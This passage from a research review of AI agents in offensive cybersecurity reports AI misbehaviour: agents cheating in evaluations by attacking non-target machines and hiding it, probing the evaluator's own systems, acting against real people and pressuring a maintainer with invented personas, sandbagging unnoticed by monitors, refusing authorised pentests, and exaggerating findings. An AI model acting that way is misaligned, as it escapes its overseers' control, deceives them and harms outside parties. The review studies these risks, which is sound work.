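Success rates and time horizons both ignore how an agent went about a task. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, used human walkthroughs to grade that. Their program, CTFJudge, has a language model summarise an expert's walkthrough of a challenge step by step, including the reason for each decision. It summarises the agent's trace in the same way, compares the two, and gives the agent a mark between 0 and 1 on each of six criteria. These are understanding of the weakness, thoroughness of the initial search, method of attack, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The overall score is a weighted average,

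CCI = Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ

where Fᵢ is the mark on criterion i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Shao and colleagues gave all six the same weight. An agent that scored 0.9 on the first two criteria and 0.4 on the other four would get about 0.57, even if it never found the flag.

The models tested are now out of date, but two results are still interesting. The first is that agents that failed usually understood the vulnerability and searched for it about as well as those that succeeded, but got lower marks for method of attack, efficiency and adaptability. This fits the view that models have more knowledge than they can use. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro got higher marks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Pro solved 24 of the 50 challenges and Flash solved 32.

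Shao and colleagues take the second result to mean that Pro reasoned more systematically, but it could also mean that Pro's attempts looked more like the walkthroughs. CTFJudge had only one walkthrough per challenge, so an agent that found a different but sound route might lose marks, as in *Pen-Strategist*. The judge and the top-scoring model were also both Claude models, which raises the possibility of bias, although the top-scoring model also solved the most challenges. Scores of this kind seem better suited to finding where an agent goes wrong than to ranking agents.

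### Leaked answers, faulty tasks and cheating

The walkthroughs that serve as training data and grading standards can also invalidate a test. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) used three practice machines with public walkthroughs and warns that a model may have been trained on them. Scoring each subtask and reading the transcripts shows how far an agent got, but can't rule out that it was reproducing a memorised solution. Agents can also look up walkthroughs during a test, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observed.

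Flaws in a test can raise or lower scores. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 browser vulnerabilities, couldn't always identify which vulnerability an attack had used, so even a perfect model would have scored below 100%. OpenAI had a second agent check the results instead.

AISI once set a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

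That was an extreme case of a common behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut outside a task's scope or against its rules, and found that every model it checked had tried it. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines that weren't the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI thinks this suggests that the details of training matter more than raw ability.

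When asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a score and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its results. It also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Attacking a machine that isn't the target is more than a scoring problem for an agent meant for penetration tests. The library tester avoided doing this by leaving the third machine alone. A benchmark that records only whether the agent found the flag would count such an attack as a success unless someone checked.

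The harness and the compute limit can each affect an agent's score as much as the model does. The conflicting AutoPenBench scores in *Pentest-R1* and *xOffense* showed this for the harness, and AISI has found that raising the compute limit changes both how capable an agent appears and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

A model may also work out that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that identified the institute by name from inside a sealed test system and inferred who was operating it. A model that knows it is being tested could behave better than usual or underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing, but its high scores give little reason to think it held back on the hacking tests. The larger worry is about tests of good behaviour, and OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as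 a limitation of its own behaviour tests.

### Tests that reached outside systems

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' misuse filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

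The route to the internet was already open, so the agents didn't break out of their test system. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within its intended limits. In other runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay away from outside systems, which the contract for a human test would normally cover. Most of the actions came from one agent pursuing one plan, so the rate of 10 runs in 122 is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

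The AI companies have had similar trouble. A 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, exposed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's arrangements. OpenAI then introduced strict controls on training and testing, and later extended its monitoring to alert staff, who can stop a model's work. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

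AISI believes its own incident and those that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported point to a shift in the risk. Capable agents that exceed their authorised scope during internal research can cause harm, as can people who misuse public models.

It isn't clear that newer models are safer in this respect. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but in AISI's simulations, published in September, Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two organisations used different tests, and a model could get better at respecting one kind of boundary while getting worse at respecting another.

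Evaluators are therefore closing off their test systems. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. OpenAI ran ExploitGym entirely offline. Restricting internet access makes the tests safer, but a real attacker would have it, so the scores may understate what the same model could do when connected.

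## Evidence of benefit to defenders

Attackers and defenders can often use the same models, so evidence that agents can break into systems doesn't show which side gains more. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders have to build their own attack agents. Zhuo also led the Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo projects, so the paper partly defends its lead author's own line of research.

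### The case for teaching agents to hack

The argument starts with the price of labour. A tailored break-in used to take a skilled person days or months, so criminals saved that effort for valuable targets and used generic automated tools on everyone else. Small organisations were safer partly because they weren't worth the trouble. An attempt is profitable on average when

pV > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth to the criminal, and c is the cost of the attempt. Suppose that a break-in at the small library would bring in $1,000 and that one attempt in fifty succeeds. The expected return is $20. A person whose time costs $60 an hour loses money after 20 minutes, but an agent that costs $2 per attempt makes a profit even though it fails 98% of the time. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that an agent doesn't have to be an expert hacker to be an effective attacker.

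They then argue that existing safeguards won't stop such attackers. Developers remove attack material from training data, train models to refuse, adjust their internal workings, filter their output and restrict who can use them. Most of these measures fail if the attacker controls the model. Someone running an open-weight model can switch off the filters and cheaply retrain the model not to refuse. Even if attack material is removed from the training data, a capable model can work out an attack from its general knowledge of software.

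Tools that look for vulnerabilities list weak points, but they are poor at showing which ones an attacker would use and how. An agent that attacks a copy of the defender's own system could show this in advance. Zhuo and colleagues therefore want better benchmarks, agents trained in practice environments, and rules that confine those agents to monitored cyber ranges.

Zhuo and colleagues consider several objections. One is that an expert agent may be unusually hard to train, because records of real attacks are scarce, labelling them takes expertise, and attackers keep changing their methods. They accept this, and add that keeping a successful agent out of criminals' hands would be even harder. Another is that criminals might avoid agents because agents are unreliable. Zhuo and colleagues reply that early phishing kits were unreliable too and still made money, and that automating only part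 of an attack can be enough. The last objection is that AI progress might stall. They think planning on that would be risky, and events since February support them. The best score they could cite on CVE-Bench was 12.5%, and OpenAI has since retired that benchmark as too easy.

The argument gives defenders a good reason to have agents that can hack, but they may not need to train them specially, because a general model might be good enough. The point about filtering training data counts against special training, because if a model can work out attacks without seeing examples, it may not need an expert's examples either.

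### Professionals and agents on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with human testers. The researchers, mostly at Stanford, tested ten professionals and several agents on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of working time over four days. A researcher watched every agent and could stop it at any time, and no agent went outside the agreed scope.

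Six of the agents already existed. The researchers also built a harness called ARTEMIS, which divides the work among helper agents, keeps notes so that it can run for many hours, and checks findings before submitting them. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Each finding earned points for technical difficulty (TC) and severity (W), and the total score was

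S = Σᵢ (TCᵢ + Wᵢ)

The severity points ran from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it got less credit for difficulty. This scoring favours sophisticated attacks, but a client may care most about the easy ones that any criminal could try.

| Place (of 15) | Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
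| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing. Two of them refused the task, although the university had authorised it, and the third stalled early on.

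Seven of ARTEMIS's 22 findings were false alarms, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case it reported that a default password had worked because a page loaded normally, but the page was the login screen again, which a person would have seen at once. ARTEMIS works with text, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through a graphical remote console. But it found a flaw in an old server that every professional missed because their browsers would not open the server's page. A team of people and agents would probably have found more than either alone.

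The version of the agent that placed second in the study cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 an hour that an average US tester earns. Summaries of the study often compare that salary with the cost of an $18-an-hour version, which placed seventh. Ten hours of the second-placed version would cost about $590, or $66 per valid finding. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings, or $87 per finding at $60 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the staff who watched the agents or checked the findings, so the agent's real cost advantage may have been small or non-existent.

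Lin and colleagues say they had too few participants for statistical tests. The university's IT staff also knew about the exercise and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Still, the network was real, and nobody had planted weaknesses for the agents to find. The study shows that by late 2025 an agent could do a short test about as well as a good professional, at least when nobody was trying to stop it. The models used in the study are now several generations old.

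The researchers didn't train any of these models, so the gains came from the harness and the choice of model. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. In a follow-up, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising where to look. Training on experts' traces might teach a model where to look, but the trial didn't test this.

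### Security fixes in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers some of the best field evidence because it publishes how many flaws it has fixed as well as how many were found. According to figures the blogger Simon Willison took from a Mozilla chart, it fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month in 2025, 258 in total. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April.

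Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains where the 423 April bugs came from. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself and attributes roughly a third of those to Mythos Preview, a third to other models and a third to older methods. AI models therefore found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or four-fifths.

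Mozilla had tried language models before, but they raised too many false alarms. This time its engineers built a harness in which the model writes and runs a test to trigger each suspected fault, which filters out most false alarms. People still had to remove duplicates, judge severity, and write and test the repairs, and more than 100 people contributed code.

A high-severity bug isn't necessarily enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection and an attacker usually needs a separate flaw for each. Mozilla generally assumes that certain kinds of crash are dangerous instead of checking whether each bug could be used in a real attack, and it spends the time saved on finding and fixing more bugs. This weakens Zhuo and colleagues' argument that defenders need to exploit flaws to set priorities. At least for a browser maker with enough engineers, triggering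 the fault and fixing it seems sufficient.

Mozilla's logs support the wider point that defenders learn from watching attacks. The model repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox using a method that people had used in earlier years, but it failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of Firefox. An ordinary list of bugs would not have shown that the redesign was working.

The higher rate of repair has continued. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla shipped more than seven times as many security fixes between February and October as in the same months of 2025. Even after months of scanning with leading models, many flaws evidently remained. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that its GPT-6 Cyber model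 had found another 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested repairs.

Comparisons between companies are harder. Many people count CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known flaws, but companies don't have to list flaws they discover themselves. Mozilla used to group many such bugs under one entry and now publishes a separate advisory for each. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

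### Anthropic's public ledger

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so that they can find and repair flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) puts the number of flaws verified by October at 129,000 or more. Outsiders can't check most of that figure, because companies often repair their own products without announcing each flaw. They can check Anthropic's reports to open-source projects, which Anthropic (2026) tracks on a public dashboard. These were the totals on 2 November:

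| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

A week later the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, counting only 217 findings marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck counted another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), VulnCheck's count of fixes is lower than the dashboard's 629 because VulnCheck used the "fixed" label in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the dashboard also counts repairs by maintainers who never replied to the report. Depending on the count, maintainers have repaired 4% or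 12% of the flaws reported to them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also treats about 1,650 duplicate findings as a sign that other people are discovering the flaws first. That seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second record of one of its own findings. The duplicates do show that the early totals were too high. As KIberblick points out, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of its tone.

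The criticism of quality is better founded. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, but the firms have reviewed only 17% of the total, and the figure includes flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. More than 3,000 reports went to maintainers without any outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck, the project had published 34 of them, of which it had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed nine. KIberblick reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings in one analysis as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

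VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks using only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company has exaggerated the danger. It may be right, but the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before criminals found them.

### Why repair sets the pace

Users are protected only once they have installed a repair. Before that, somebody has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, test it and release it. Suppose that attackers would independently find a particular flaw at an average rate of λ times a month, and that it takes T months for the repair to reach users. If the rate stays constant, the chance that attackers find the flaw first is

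1 − e^(−λT)

If λ is one-twelfth per month, or once a year on average, the chance that attackers get to the flaw first is 8% for a repair that takes one month and 63% for one that takes a year. If better models double λ, the one-month figure rises to 15%, and defenders have to finish the repair in half the time to bring it back to 8%. Discovering the flaw reduces the risk only because it lets defenders begin the repair.

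In open-source software, flaws can be found faster than maintainers repair them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had repaired 97, according to totals from the company's dashboard preserved by Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists. By November the share repaired had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still waiting had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers were repairing just over three a day. At that rate, the backlog would take nearly four years to clear even if no more reports arrived. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since some reports are wrong or trivial and maintainers can repair the worst flaws first.

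Repair goes faster where the software's owner pays for it. Mozilla could assign more than 100 people to repairs. In its first update on Glasswing, Anthropic said that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Volunteers who maintain free software can't hire more staff to handle security reports. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity issues only in public, because there were too many to handle privately.

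Checking findings before reporting them also helps. KIberblick, which runs a small AI scanning service, says it verified and reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and that 80% of the flaws are now fixed. The company is describing its own product, and 120 reports are much easier to handle than 5,000. But its account fits Mozilla's experience that a demonstrated flaw is easier to deal with than a suspected one.

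Publishing a repair can reveal the flaw to anyone who studies the change to the code. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that an open-weight model could identify flaws from Firefox fixes before users had received them. Antipov reports that Mozilla has responded by moving to weekly updates and keeping some revealing tests private until the repair ships. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. A short deadline may speed up repairs, but publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw would also help attackers.

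### Keeping client data in-house

Firefox and curl are open source, so sending their code to a hosted model reveals little beyond the flaws it finds. But in a penetration test of a private network, the provider of a hosted model would receive the client's passwords and details of its unfixed weaknesses. Running a model on the client's own machines avoids this. It also prevents a provider from withdrawing the model during a test or adding a filter that makes it refuse authorised work.

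This is an argument for local models, and only partly for specially trained ones. A hospital would get the same privacy from a large general open-weight model, and AISI found the best of these were only months behind closed models on its tests. Special training matters more when the hospital can't afford the hardware for a large model. PrivEsc-LLM, the small Linux model, was built for that situation, but its advantage will shrink as small general models improve.

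The disadvantage of local models is that no provider can notice a criminal misusing one and cut off access. Honest testers also lose the provider's oversight, so only their own monitoring will catch an agent that strays onto a machine outside the agreed scope. In the Stanford trial, one person watched the agents and another watched the network, and a small security firm may not have staff for either job.

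However, a security firm can protect its clients' data by training a small model and running it in-house, without publishing the weights. Criminals would then have to steal the model instead of downloading it. Protecting client data is therefore a weak reason to release specialised attack models to everyone.

### How much expert traces contribute

Every field result described here came from AI companies' own models running in a harness. Mozilla first used Claude Opus 4.6, then put Mythos Preview into the same system and found more bugs. Anthropic's reports also came from its Claude models. None of the published accounts attributes the results to training on red teamers' traces.

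In February, Zhuo and colleagues expected that agents relying on a fixed workflow would find only non-critical flaws, and that discovering unknown ones would require agents trained in security environments. Two months later, Mozilla had fixed 180 high-severity bugs that a general model from Anthropic had found in a workflow designed by Mozilla's engineers. Either special training was less necessary than Zhuo and colleagues thought, or Anthropic had already given the model similar training. We can't tell which, because the accounts of these projects don't describe the models' training data.

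No study has isolated the effect of expert traces on how many real flaws defenders find or repair. The walkthrough experiments measured success on practice targets, and the Stanford trial compared finished agents. A proper test would compare agents trained on expert traces with agents trained on machine-made ones on a live network, and count valid findings, false alarms and completed repairs.

Lin and colleagues recorded their ten professionals' screens and methods, the kind of first-hand traces such a test would need. But they used the recordings to study how people work and promised to delete them after a set period.

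Records of break-ins would also do little for maintainers who are short of time. They need help confirming vulnerability reports, writing fixes and testing that the fixes don't break anything else. Records of experienced engineers doing that work might benefit defenders more than records of red teamers, and would be less useful to criminals.

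## Evidence from real attacks and studies of uplift

In autumn 2026, criminals used AI agents to attack companies in several countries, often running the agents in free software that security testers also use. These cases are more realistic than any benchmark, but they don't measure uplift directly, because nobody knows how many of these companies the criminals would have broken into without the agents.

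### The Cairn campaign

Cairn is an open-source harness that coordinates several agents working on one problem. The user sets a starting point and a goal, and the agents post their findings on a shared board, where the user can add hints. Both professional testers and criminals use it for hacking, though its author says that was not its intended purpose.

*Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes more than 20 Cairn control panels that criminals had apparently left open to anyone on the internet. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could read the targets, instructions and results in them.

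The busiest operator, a Chinese speaker, began attacking online shops in the US, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September. Satter (2026) examined this operator separately for Reuters in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had breached those of more than 100 companies. The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The agents appeared to use both DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code. Fagerland estimated the AI costs at about $5,000, or $50 per success.

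That works out at about $4 per attempt, and roughly one attempt in twelve succeeded, so the operator would break even if the average success was worth $50. The estimate leaves out the cost of servers and the operator's time. Reuters also couldn't establish how much data the agents took, so the campaign's profit is unknown.

The clearest sign of uplift is how much work one operator did. A hundred successes at 23 hours each total 2,300 hours in about three weeks. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to work that long, even without counting the failures. A skilled intruder might have needed less time per site, but could not have worked on so many sites at once.

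The agents also showed some skill. In one case they found no way into a large company's main application, looked for related systems, and reported breaking into one after hours of trial and error. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that this was not beginner's work. He had assumed that criminals would have to supervise their agents, but changed his mind after watching these.

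The breaches varied in seriousness. The farm-equipment maker Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The home-appliance maker SharkNinja said the agents had entered a separate site that held only product support information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a site that a supplier runs for it. Other victims didn't reply, so the total of more than 100 depends largely on the agents' own records. Agents sometimes mistake plausible output for success, as ARTEMIS did with the login page in the Stanford trial.

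Fagerland could watch only operators who had failed to protect their panels. All of them seemed to want money. He saw no obvious state espionage, but he notes that state hackers would probably know how to secure a control panel. He also found open panels that apparently belonged to legitimate red teams and exposed their clients' weaknesses to anyone who looked.

Other criminals used Cairn too. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three groups or individuals that abused it. Mirko Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, describes a campaign in which attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targeted organisations. That success rate is much higher than one in twelve, but the two figures may come from different ways of choosing and counting targets.

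### Testing tools that criminals adopted

ARTEX is more closely connected to professional testing, because its developer built it for penetration tests. The user enters a target, a goal and the permitted scope, and several agents then plan and carry out the attack, according to *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは* (村田, 2026), an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia. Entering a scope can help an honest tester stay within a contract, but the software has no way to check that the target's owner agreed to the test.

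In late September someone began using ARTEX against South Korean banks. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that at least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local media. Shinhan Bank said the attack had compromised the personal information of about 25,000 customers, and KB Kookmin Bank reported a leak affecting 119. The security company CrowdStrike attributed the campaign to one person, probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. This person used Claude to help with the break-ins and also asked it where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data.

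The Japanese security company GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ found ARTEX on a server that someone had used to target about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same industry. Its report, *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), describes six more servers that ran AI attacks almost exclusively on Japanese firms. Eight of the targeted companies had already announced data leaks in September or October. The security company concludes that one group caused several of the leaks. The overlap between the targets and the companies that reported leaks supports that conclusion, but it doesn't rule out another intruder in any particular case.

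Spies as well as criminals have adopted the tool. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that an espionage group combined it with DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack several high-value targets.

ARTEX's author said on 8 October that the tool was for academic research and authorised tests, and stopped publishing it. A week later the South Korean security company AhnLab reported that other people were distributing modified copies. A published harness is therefore as hard to withdraw as an open-weight model. AhnLab also found 600 public internet addresses running ARTEX, but said it couldn't classify all of them as attackers.

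The same caution applies to a larger count from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC. Working with foreign security firms, it identified about 1,000 servers, online since October, that it suspected of supporting AI-driven attacks. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that most of them hosted tools such as ARTEX and seemed to be used to look for weaknesses. The count shows that the tools have spread widely, but not how many break-ins succeeded.

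### How much the people did

The security company Trend Micro examined three more sets of attack servers aimed at Japan and found that AI played a very different role in each, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

The most automated case used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source testing tool, which divided the work among 44 agents. In a short period in October, the tool checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. It produced a report on each with an index of the evidence, much like what a client receives from a penetration test. Trend Micro gives no number of successful break-ins, so the 19 organisations are known targets but not necessarily victims.

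In the second case, a person led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and build tools. The campaign lasted 24 days, and the intruder stole land and business records, passwords and email data from at least one server. In the third, an experienced operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October, and AI seems to have helped only with writing the tools. This operator already had well-established methods, so AI probably added less.

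The best-known earlier case is from 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that a group the company believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of key decisions in each attack. The group got Claude to cooperate partly by pretending to be a security firm doing authorised tests. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

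| Case | Known targets | Reported result | AI models | Main human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | About 30 organisations | A small number breached | Claude | Chose targets and made key decisions |
| Cairn, online shops, 2026 | More than 1,200 sites | More than 100 companies breached | DeepSeek and Claude, apparently | Wrote brief instructions and automated the supply of targets |
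| ARTEX, South Korean banks, 2026 | At least 9 banks | Two banks gave figures for leaked customer data | Claude and others | Directed the campaign and looked for buyers |
| CyberStrikeAI, 2026 | At least 19 organisations | No number of breaches given | Unknown | Ran a platform that automated the whole process |

Between the 2025 case and the Cairn campaign, the number of targets rose and the human role shrank. This is consistent with the rapid improvement in agents on cyber ranges over the same period. But part of the difference comes from the attackers' goals, because spies want particular organisations, while a thief can attack whichever shops turn out to be vulnerable.

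Trend Micro draws a more cautious conclusion than Fagerland. Its *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) argues that attackers still get in through outdated systems and configuration mistakes, as they always have, and that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". The two views are compatible, because an agent that tries a thousand systems is dangerous even if it gets into only the poorly secured ones. For the owner of a small shop, the main change is that someone now tries to break in.

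### Official warnings and the share of flaws exploited

Individual cases can't show whether attacks in general have become more common, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

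The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*). Both agencies can see incidents that victims never make public. However, a rise in detected AI attacks may partly reflect better detection, since investigators began looking for tools like ARTEX only after the first cases became known.

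At least one case complicates the NCSC's judgement that the attacks are not novel. Zeljka Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that agents directed by Cairn exploited a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts. Patching can't stop an attack on a flaw that nobody has reported, although other precautions may limit the damage. A new flaw can still be of a familiar kind, so the NCSC may be right about methods, and one case is too few to show a trend.

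VulnCheck, the company that criticised Anthropic's ledger, found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the public record had grown by more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. If the share held at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws would have doubled too, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

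The doubling doesn't prove that AI made attackers twice as effective, because much of the growth in the total comes from defenders and researchers using AI to find more flaws. Attackers also may not exploit some flaws from 2026 until next year. The share misses much of what agents do. It counts each exploited flaw once, whether criminals use it against one company or a thousand, and omits break-ins through weak passwords or badly configured servers. The Cairn campaign could have doubled in size without changing VulnCheck's percentage.

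### What a controlled trial would measure

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an early controlled trial of uplift. Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half with experience in offensive security and half without. Each volunteer attempted one hacking exercise with ordinary internet access, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

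That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the volunteers were getting advice from a 2024 model, whereas the Cairn agents did nearly all the work themselves. In addition, everyone used the model in the second exercise, so any benefit from it can't be separated from the effects of practice and tiredness after the first.

A trial from another field avoided that problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The researchers published their plan in advance and used blinding to keep their expectations from influencing the results. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. But on four of the five individual tasks, the group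 with language models had the higher success rate.

So few people finished that the main comparison could hardly have detected a moderate benefit. Suppose that a share p₁ of one group succeeds and a share p₂ of the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If a tool doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, detecting this would take about 320 people in each group. If it raised the rate from 40% to 60%, about 94 would be enough. A cybersecurity trial should therefore include tasks that a fair number of people can complete without help, and it should record the stages each person reaches as well as whether they finish.

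A good cybersecurity trial would keep the random assignment and the published plan but measure the result differently. If an agent can run for 23 hours on a few lines of instructions, a one-hour chatbot session is too short to show most of the benefit. The researchers should let the agents run for days and record how many separate targets each participant breaches, how many hours the participant works and how much the AI costs. The targets should be new, so that neither people nor models can look up a walkthrough, and some should have active defenders. The whole trial would have to run on a sealed cyber range.

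To test what expert traces add, the trial would need at least four groups. The first would use ordinary tools. The other three would use the same harness with different versions of one model: the original, one trained on machine-made traces, and one trained on experts' traces. Comparing the first two groups would show what a general agent adds, and comparing the last two would show whether experts' traces help more than machine-made ones. Each group should include novices and professionals, because a tool that lets a novice do a professional's job creates a different risk from one that makes a professional faster.

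Speed is the hardest requirement to meet. The biology trial ran in the summer of 2025, and newer models had replaced the ones it tested by the time the results appeared. A careful cybersecurity trial would probably face the same delay, so its result would be more useful for comparing kinds of tools than for estimating current danger.

### General models were enough

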